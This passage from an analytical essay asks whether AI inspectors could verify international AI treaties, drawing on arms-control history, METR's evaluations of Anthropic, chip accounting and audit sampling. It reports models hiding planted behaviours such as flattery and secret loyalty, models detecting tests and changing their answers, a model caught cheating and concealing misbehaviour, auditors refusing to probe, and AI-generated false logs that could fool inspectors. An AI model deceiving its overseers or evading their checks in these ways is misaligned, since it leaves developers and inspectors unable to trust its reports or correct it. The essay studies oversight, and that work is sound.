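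The experiment is weak evidence of how an AI inspector would perform under a treaty. The researchers told the models to deceive, so the results cannot show how often a model would choose to. The Guards in Debate and Backdoor Code received the whole transcript or program, whereas a treaty inspector might never see the system that mattered. The government or company being inspected would also control access and could coach its staff. A chain of overseers depends on each system that passes a check being safe to use for the next one, and two rival governments might not agree that it is. A 400-point gap in people's preferences between chatbots is a rough measure of ability, and nobody knows how large the gap would be between an AI inspector and a frontier system.

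### AI auditors and hidden behaviour

Other researchers have built AI auditors that question a model to find out whether training has given it harmful tendencies. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Anthropic used such agents to test Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025, and describes two later tools. Petri simulates a situation, including the people and programs in it, and tests how the model reacts over a long conversation. Bloom examines one kind of bad behaviour in more depth.

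To measure how well an auditor works, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 such models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and does not admit to it when asked directly. An AI investigator then examines the models with whatever auditing tools the researchers give it.

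The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The investigator did better with models trained on invented documents than with models trained on examples of the behaviour itself. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the audits harder still. A developer that wanted to hide something could therefore choose the method that auditors find most difficult. The 56 models differ in their secrets and training, so AuditBench does not measure what happens as the audited model becomes more capable than the auditor.

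*ANCHOR* describes a different weakness. An auditor has to act like a terrorist to find out whether a model would help one, but existing auditors either refuse or fail to draw out the harmful behaviour, so their reports make the model look safer than it is. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

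### What human evaluators learned from closer access

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten working days to test it on five tasks over a remote connection. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve publication. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

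That autumn, METR's staff did a much deeper review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with about 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

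Evaluators who looked only at released models could easily have missed this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, thezvi notes that the public models' scores are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That explanation is untenable once the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's staff already knew how to interpret such scores but had lacked this information. Even after receiving it they were uncertain, and their view of what might slow further progress changed several times as Anthropic gave them more detail.

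The review also let METR check Anthropic's public August risk report against a private version and other internal data. METR found that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

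Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, since a report meant to warn about rapid progress could spread it.

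METR considers closer access increasingly necessary. It was reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. But METR said it could become more worried if later models seemed better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators cannot rule that out with a short test before release.

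### Pledges and practice

In a 12 September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised something similar. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent outside audits. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still largely control what outsiders can see, investigate and publish.

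Anthropic began to put its pledge into practice on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove certain narrow categories of information, but METR may publicly object. These terms are better for METR than those of the November review, which began earlier and let Anthropic remove anything not already public.

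Other evaluators have less freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access, with METR at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

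Evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

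Anthropic compares its arrangement to stationing government examiners permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But regulators choose the bank examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

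## Which lessons from arms inspections apply to AI inspectors

Since at least 2023, researchers have studied arms control to find ways to verify agreements on AI. They have written mostly about what inspectors would be allowed to see, and much less about whether inspectors would understand it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compared three kinds of nuclear agreement: promises not to acquire weapons, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and bans on testing. The strongest verification system for each kind had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. Baker concluded that states could probably manage the difficulties of verifying AI rules too, at least for training that needs thousands of specialised chips. They would first have to develop ways of checking the chips without exposing their users' secrets.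 He acknowledges that his optimism rests partly on thin evidence. The Additional Protocol, for example, has a clean record partly because no state is known to have built a secret nuclear fuel plant while applying it.

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues drew on five agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. They say that the OPCW's power to make challenge inspections has been crucial to its effectiveness, although no member had ever requested one. They argue more convincingly that an AI inspectorate would need strong technical staff to interpret tests of models and keep up with new methods.

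Later work goes into more detail about access and information. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools the IAEA uses to assess states. Researchers could soon build a public database of news, patents and shipping records, because they wouldn't need anyone's consent. Voluntary reports would depend on AI developers' goodwill. Full inventories of data centre hardware are the least feasible of the three, because they would require an international body with the power to demand them.

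The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held a two-day research event in April 2026 to look for lessons in its database of arms control treaties. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) found that states inspected each other in 95 per cent of the verification arrangements in two-party treaties. In treaties with more members, nearly half of the arrangements used an international body. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) found that such bodies handle 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored treaties from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. START I, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The score includes factors such as depth of access and inspectors'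 independence but not their skill, so a treaty could score well even if its inspectors misunderstood what they saw. Only the first of these studies discusses inspectors' ability, mainly as a problem of pay and staff turnover.

Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, that better monitoring can make agreement harder. He imagines the United States and China declaring their largest training runs to each other. The records that prove compliance could also reveal how fast a laboratory works or how much computing power a state could mobilise in a crisis. A more capable monitor could infer more from the same records, so the inspected state would want to hand over less. That would leave more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement could use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which would revive the fear of spying. Daley wants monitoring systems that let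 the inspected party verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

By this argument, states might accept a less capable AI inspector more readily because it could infer less from what it saw. But this advantage could be temporary, since a better system might later analyse any records the inspectors kept.

### Physical evidence and model behaviour

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can measure physical things without being as capable as the party they inspect, but must be as capable as that party to judge an AI system's capabilities. The first claim fits the history of arms control. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical. A 1987 treaty banned one and allowed the other, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the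 neutrons from their warheads.

The second claim is too strong, because it is often easier to recognise a success than to achieve one. If a model breaks into a test computer, a judge who could not have done so can still see that it succeeded. A failure is harder to interpret, because a weaker judge may not know whether the model could not do the task or did not really try.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, leave no trace comparable to uranium dust. A material balance can reveal that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store, but it can't detect the theft of weights because copying a file leaves the original in place. Chips, however, are physical objects that inspectors can count, and they use electricity and give off heat. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, finds that many proposals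 treat control of advanced chips much like control of nuclear material.

A model may also change its own behaviour under inspection, whereas in Iraq it was engineers who hid missile parts before inspectors arrived. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, leading models can detect when they are being tested, with an accuracy of up to 80 per cent in one study, and adjust their answers. Inspectors could make tests look more like ordinary use, but they would have to keep improving the tests as models got better at recognising them.

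Finally, an AI inspector might have the same flaws as the system it inspects, especially if developers trained both on similar data or trained one on the other's output. Suppose that two AI inspectors each miss 20 per cent of violations. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of violations will get past both (0.2 × 0.2), but if they have the same blind spot, both will miss the same 20 per cent and the second inspector will add nothing. If the inspected system shares that blind spot, it might even produce the kind of violations that the inspectors miss. It is uncertain how often this would happen, but the risk is a good reason to use inspectors from different developers and to keep some checks that involve no AI.

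### Authority can matter more than skill

IAEA inspectors went to Tuwaitha for years without entering Building 80, and OPCW inspectors learned much more about Syria's weapons once its new government let them in. In Iran, by contrast, IAEA inspectors knew the bombed plants well but have not been able to get into them.

An AI inspector's authority would be the right to examine data centres, computing records and unreleased models, and to question the people who made the models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that inspectors could visit data centres using existing methods, but that the most demanding audits, which include continuous monitoring for deliberate deception, are not yet feasible. The legal rights, however, are mostly missing. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, depends on companies to give it access before release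 and cannot block a model it considers unsafe.

Iraq is a poor model for giving AI inspectors stronger rights, because it accepted inspections as a result of losing a war. Duelfer, in *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*, calls those inspections coercive disarmament rather than arms control. The United States and China are unlikely to lose a war that would force them to accept inspections of their data centres.

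This objection concerns how UNSCOM obtained its rights and does not make such rights less useful. States have also granted inspectors authority voluntarily, usually in stages. Baker notes that the IAEA gained new powers fastest when a majority vote was enough, and much more slowly when each state had to ratify a change. He therefore recommends starting with a limited AI inspectorate whose powers states could easily extend.

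Inspectors also need to use the powers they have. Kelley argues that the IAEA has in practice forfeited its right to special inspections by making only two minor attempts to use it in about 50 years, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would avoid this by having unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests several triggers, including missed reports and computing patterns that do not match declared work. A state could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

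The lesson applies strongly to data centres, records and staff. It applies less strongly to judging models, because inspectors with full rights of access can still misinterpret what they see, as UNSCOM's chemical inspectors did when they accepted biological bombs as chemical ones.

### Dismissed techniques need watching

Specialists ruled out electromagnetic enrichment because better methods existed, but Iraq did not need the best method. AI regulators could make a similar mistake if their rules cover only the most efficient way to build a powerful system, which is usually one very large training run in one very large data centre.

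Suppose an agreement requires states to declare any site with more than 10,000 advanced chips. A state links 20 undeclared sites with 5,000 chips each. Slow connections waste 60 per cent of their capacity, so the 100,000 chips do the work of 40,000. No commercial company would choose this arrangement, but the state has gained four times the computing power of a site at the limit without declaring anything. Daley mentions that rules about training have another gap, because a finished model can gain abilities by doing more computing for each answer, without a new training run.

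Inspectors cannot investigate every bad idea, and most bad ideas fail. Iraq's electromagnetic uranium separators performed very poorly, and inspectors who had spent the 1980s looking for such obsolete machines would have had less time to look for centrifuges.

Inspectors can often watch for wasteful methods without searching for each one, because waste leaves traces. Tarmiya used far too much electricity for the transformer factory it was supposed to be, and the 20 linked sites would need two and a half times as many chips as an efficient data centre doing the same work. Whoever writes the rules should ask what a cheat could do at ten times the normal cost, then check whether sales records or electricity use would reveal it. This lesson applies to AI and takes little effort to follow. People should do at least some of this work themselves, because an AI inspector trained on experts' writing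 might dismiss the same methods the experts dismiss.

### Input records can expose a better-informed party

UNSCOM exposed Iraq's production of biological agents by comparing suppliers' records of growth media with the amount hospitals could have used. The closest AI equivalent is accounting for chips. Suppose manufacturers' records show deliveries of 130,000 advanced chips to a country. Its declared data centres hold 100,000, and inspectors have confirmed that it scrapped another 10,000. The country would have to explain the remaining 20,000. This calculation is simple enough for a clerk, or for an AI inspector much weaker than the systems running on those chips.

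Inspectors could use other records in the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so documents from the suppliers of those components could help reveal a hidden site. Infrared satellite images might show the site's heat, though an underwater or very well secured site could escape notice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers, which would help identify users who own no chips. It rates these audits as relatively invasive.

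The records would show what a country could have done but not what it did. UNSCOM met the same limit when it tried to work out how much anthrax Iraq had made. The limit is more serious for AI because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same number of chips, so a balance that was reassuring one year may be less reassuring the next. A country that steals a finished model may not need to make any suspicious purchases.

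A capable AI system might also help its developer invent false logs that agree with one another. Iraq had to coach witnesses for years to support one false date, whereas a computer could generate millions of matching entries overnight. Inspectors should therefore give more weight to records that the inspected party does not control, such as a foreign manufacturer's deliveries, and should not reveal every record they hold. With these precautions, comparing records is the most useful of the six lessons for a less capable inspector, because the inspector can do it without understanding the system being inspected. It works well for finding hidden chips but poorly for finding out how they were used.

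### Insiders and borrowed experts narrow the gap

The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991 in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, it employed over 50,000 people but stayed secret until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Inspections in Iraq showed that borrowed experts can be as valuable as defectors. According to Kelley, the IAEA needed borrowed experts again in Libya, where member states agreed that two specialists from nuclear-armed states should examine the bomb drawings. By then the IAEA had its own centrifuge experts because of its experience in Iraq, so inspectors can learn from the experts they borrow.

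AI inspectors could similarly draw on whistleblowers and on engineers from AI companies. But the companies pay much better than inspectorates do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most of its staff to seven years, which drives away experienced people. Wasil and colleagues cite a 1946 American report that predicted it would be hard to recruit good people for work that was only policing, and they suggest that an AI body also do constructive research.

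Money would not solve the deeper problem of finding inspectors who have built the kind of thing they inspect. Iraq's engineers were trying to build a nuclear weapon, and five governments that had already built one could lend people who had done the work. The developer of the most capable AI system may have built something that nobody else has.

Even an AI model's own engineers may be unable to explain it fully. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for examining models' internal workings do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. An insider could therefore reveal a hidden data centre or a suppressed test result, but might not know whether the model would deceive an inspector. There may also be fewer insiders, since AI developers employ far fewer people than Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, did.

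The parties could borrow an AI system instead of a person. As long as several developers are only a few months apart, a competitor's best model might be nearly as capable as the one under inspection. But the inspected developer would have to expose its secrets to a competitor's product, which it would probably resist. Insiders and borrowed experts would help AI inspectors learn what developers had done, but they would help less with understanding a model's capabilities, and even less if one developer moved far ahead.

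### Fixed lists age

Novichoks were missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules for more than 20 years. An AI inspector would have equivalents of these schedules, such as a set of tests for dangerous abilities or a threshold for how much computing a training run may use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The omission of Novichoks shows that they are too generous to the Convention, but they are right that AI changes faster.

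Suppose that an international body takes two years to revise its inspector's tests. Suppose also that the length of task that the best AI systems can complete doubles every four months, slightly more slowly than the 3.6 months reported in 2026. Two years contain six doublings:

growth during the revision = 2^(24/4) = 2^6 = 64

If the longest task in the tests takes a person 8 hours, and that is the limit of what the best systems can do when the revision begins, by the end of the revision the best systems will be able to do tasks that take a person 512 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks. The tests will still show that a system can do 8-hour tasks, but they will not distinguish a system that can do 16-hour tasks from one that can do 512-hour tasks.

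The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Time to revise the tests | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |

Two years would be quick by the standards of arms control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency was founded.

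The factor of 64 refers to the length of tasks a model can complete. It doesn't make the inspector 64 times worse at detecting violations, because detection depends on what the inspector is looking for. Counting chips gets no harder when the models running on them improve, while an inspector looking for sabotage in a long research project might have been inadequate from the start. In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, the same gap in general ability led to very different estimates of how often oversight would succeed, depending on the game. They also assume that general ability affects skill at a game only within a certain range. Below that range, a slightly better system still plays just as badly, and above it, further improvement makes no difference.

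Inspectors could avoid some of this delay with a broad rule like the Convention's general purpose criterion. Such a rule might ban developing a system that can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, whether or not an approved test covers that ability. But states may not trust inspectors with so much discretion. Russia, for example, has complained about the IAEA's judgements of whole states. Developers can also fairly expect to know in advance what will break the rules.

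The risk that lists become outdated is more urgent for AI than it was for chemistry, but inspectors need not give up lists. Lists can set the minimum that everyone must declare and test, alongside a broad ban. The parties could also let technical staff add new tests without renegotiating, and make old thresholds expire unless the parties renew them. AI inspectors should be able to use new tests without asking permission, unlike OPCW inspectors, who needed the inspected state's permission to look for unlisted chemicals.

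### Absence is hard to prove

Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons, and even a cooperative state can wait a long time for inspectors to clear it. According to Baker, the IAEA's report on 2021 listed 132 states with both a standard safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of them.

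An AI inspector would face this problem too. It could not be sure that a country had no undeclared data centre or hidden copy of a model, or that a model it had tested lacked a dangerous ability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that tests can reveal an ability but cannot prove that a model lacks it.

Inspectors can make stronger claims about declared work. Suppose that a data centre keeps a record of every computing job and that an AI inspector can rerun any job to check its record. If 1 per cent of the records are false, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones are all true is:

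0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If all 300 records checked prove true, the inspector can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all records are false, however many there are. But if the jobs are of similar size, 1 per cent of the work of a data centre with 100,000 chips is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all the time. The method also fails if the inspector cannot recognise a forbidden job when rerunning one.

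The IAEA's correct assessment of Iraq's nuclear programme in 2003 is a reason not to be too pessimistic about AI inspections. According to Kelley, the agency had a large standing team by then and Iraq was cooperating extensively. The largest AI training runs, like nuclear programmes, need big installations and a lot of power. With similar access and enough time, inspectors might establish that a country was not doing one. They could not establish that it had no copied model file, because such a file fits on a few disks.

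How much certainty about compliance to require is a political question. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither number followed from the science of detecting explosions. Partly because of this dispute, the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way to cheat as proof that the agreement was worthless. Daley predicts, "We will not prove the negative," and argues that detecting serious cheating in time to respond is enough.

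*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter rule. If inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance that AI hardware is not doing forbidden work, its owner must switch it off, and inspectors or monitoring devices must keep checking that it stays off. Even a very limited inspector could check this, because it is much easier to tell whether a machine is drawing power than what it is computing. A major drawback is that states would also lose the legitimate uses of the hardware. The rule would also apply only to machines that inspectors knew about.

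This last lesson therefore applies fully to hidden copies of models and to what models can do, but less to large training runs. If a treaty required AI inspectors to prove that no dangerous model existed anywhere, their task would be harder than the one arms inspectors faced in Iraq.
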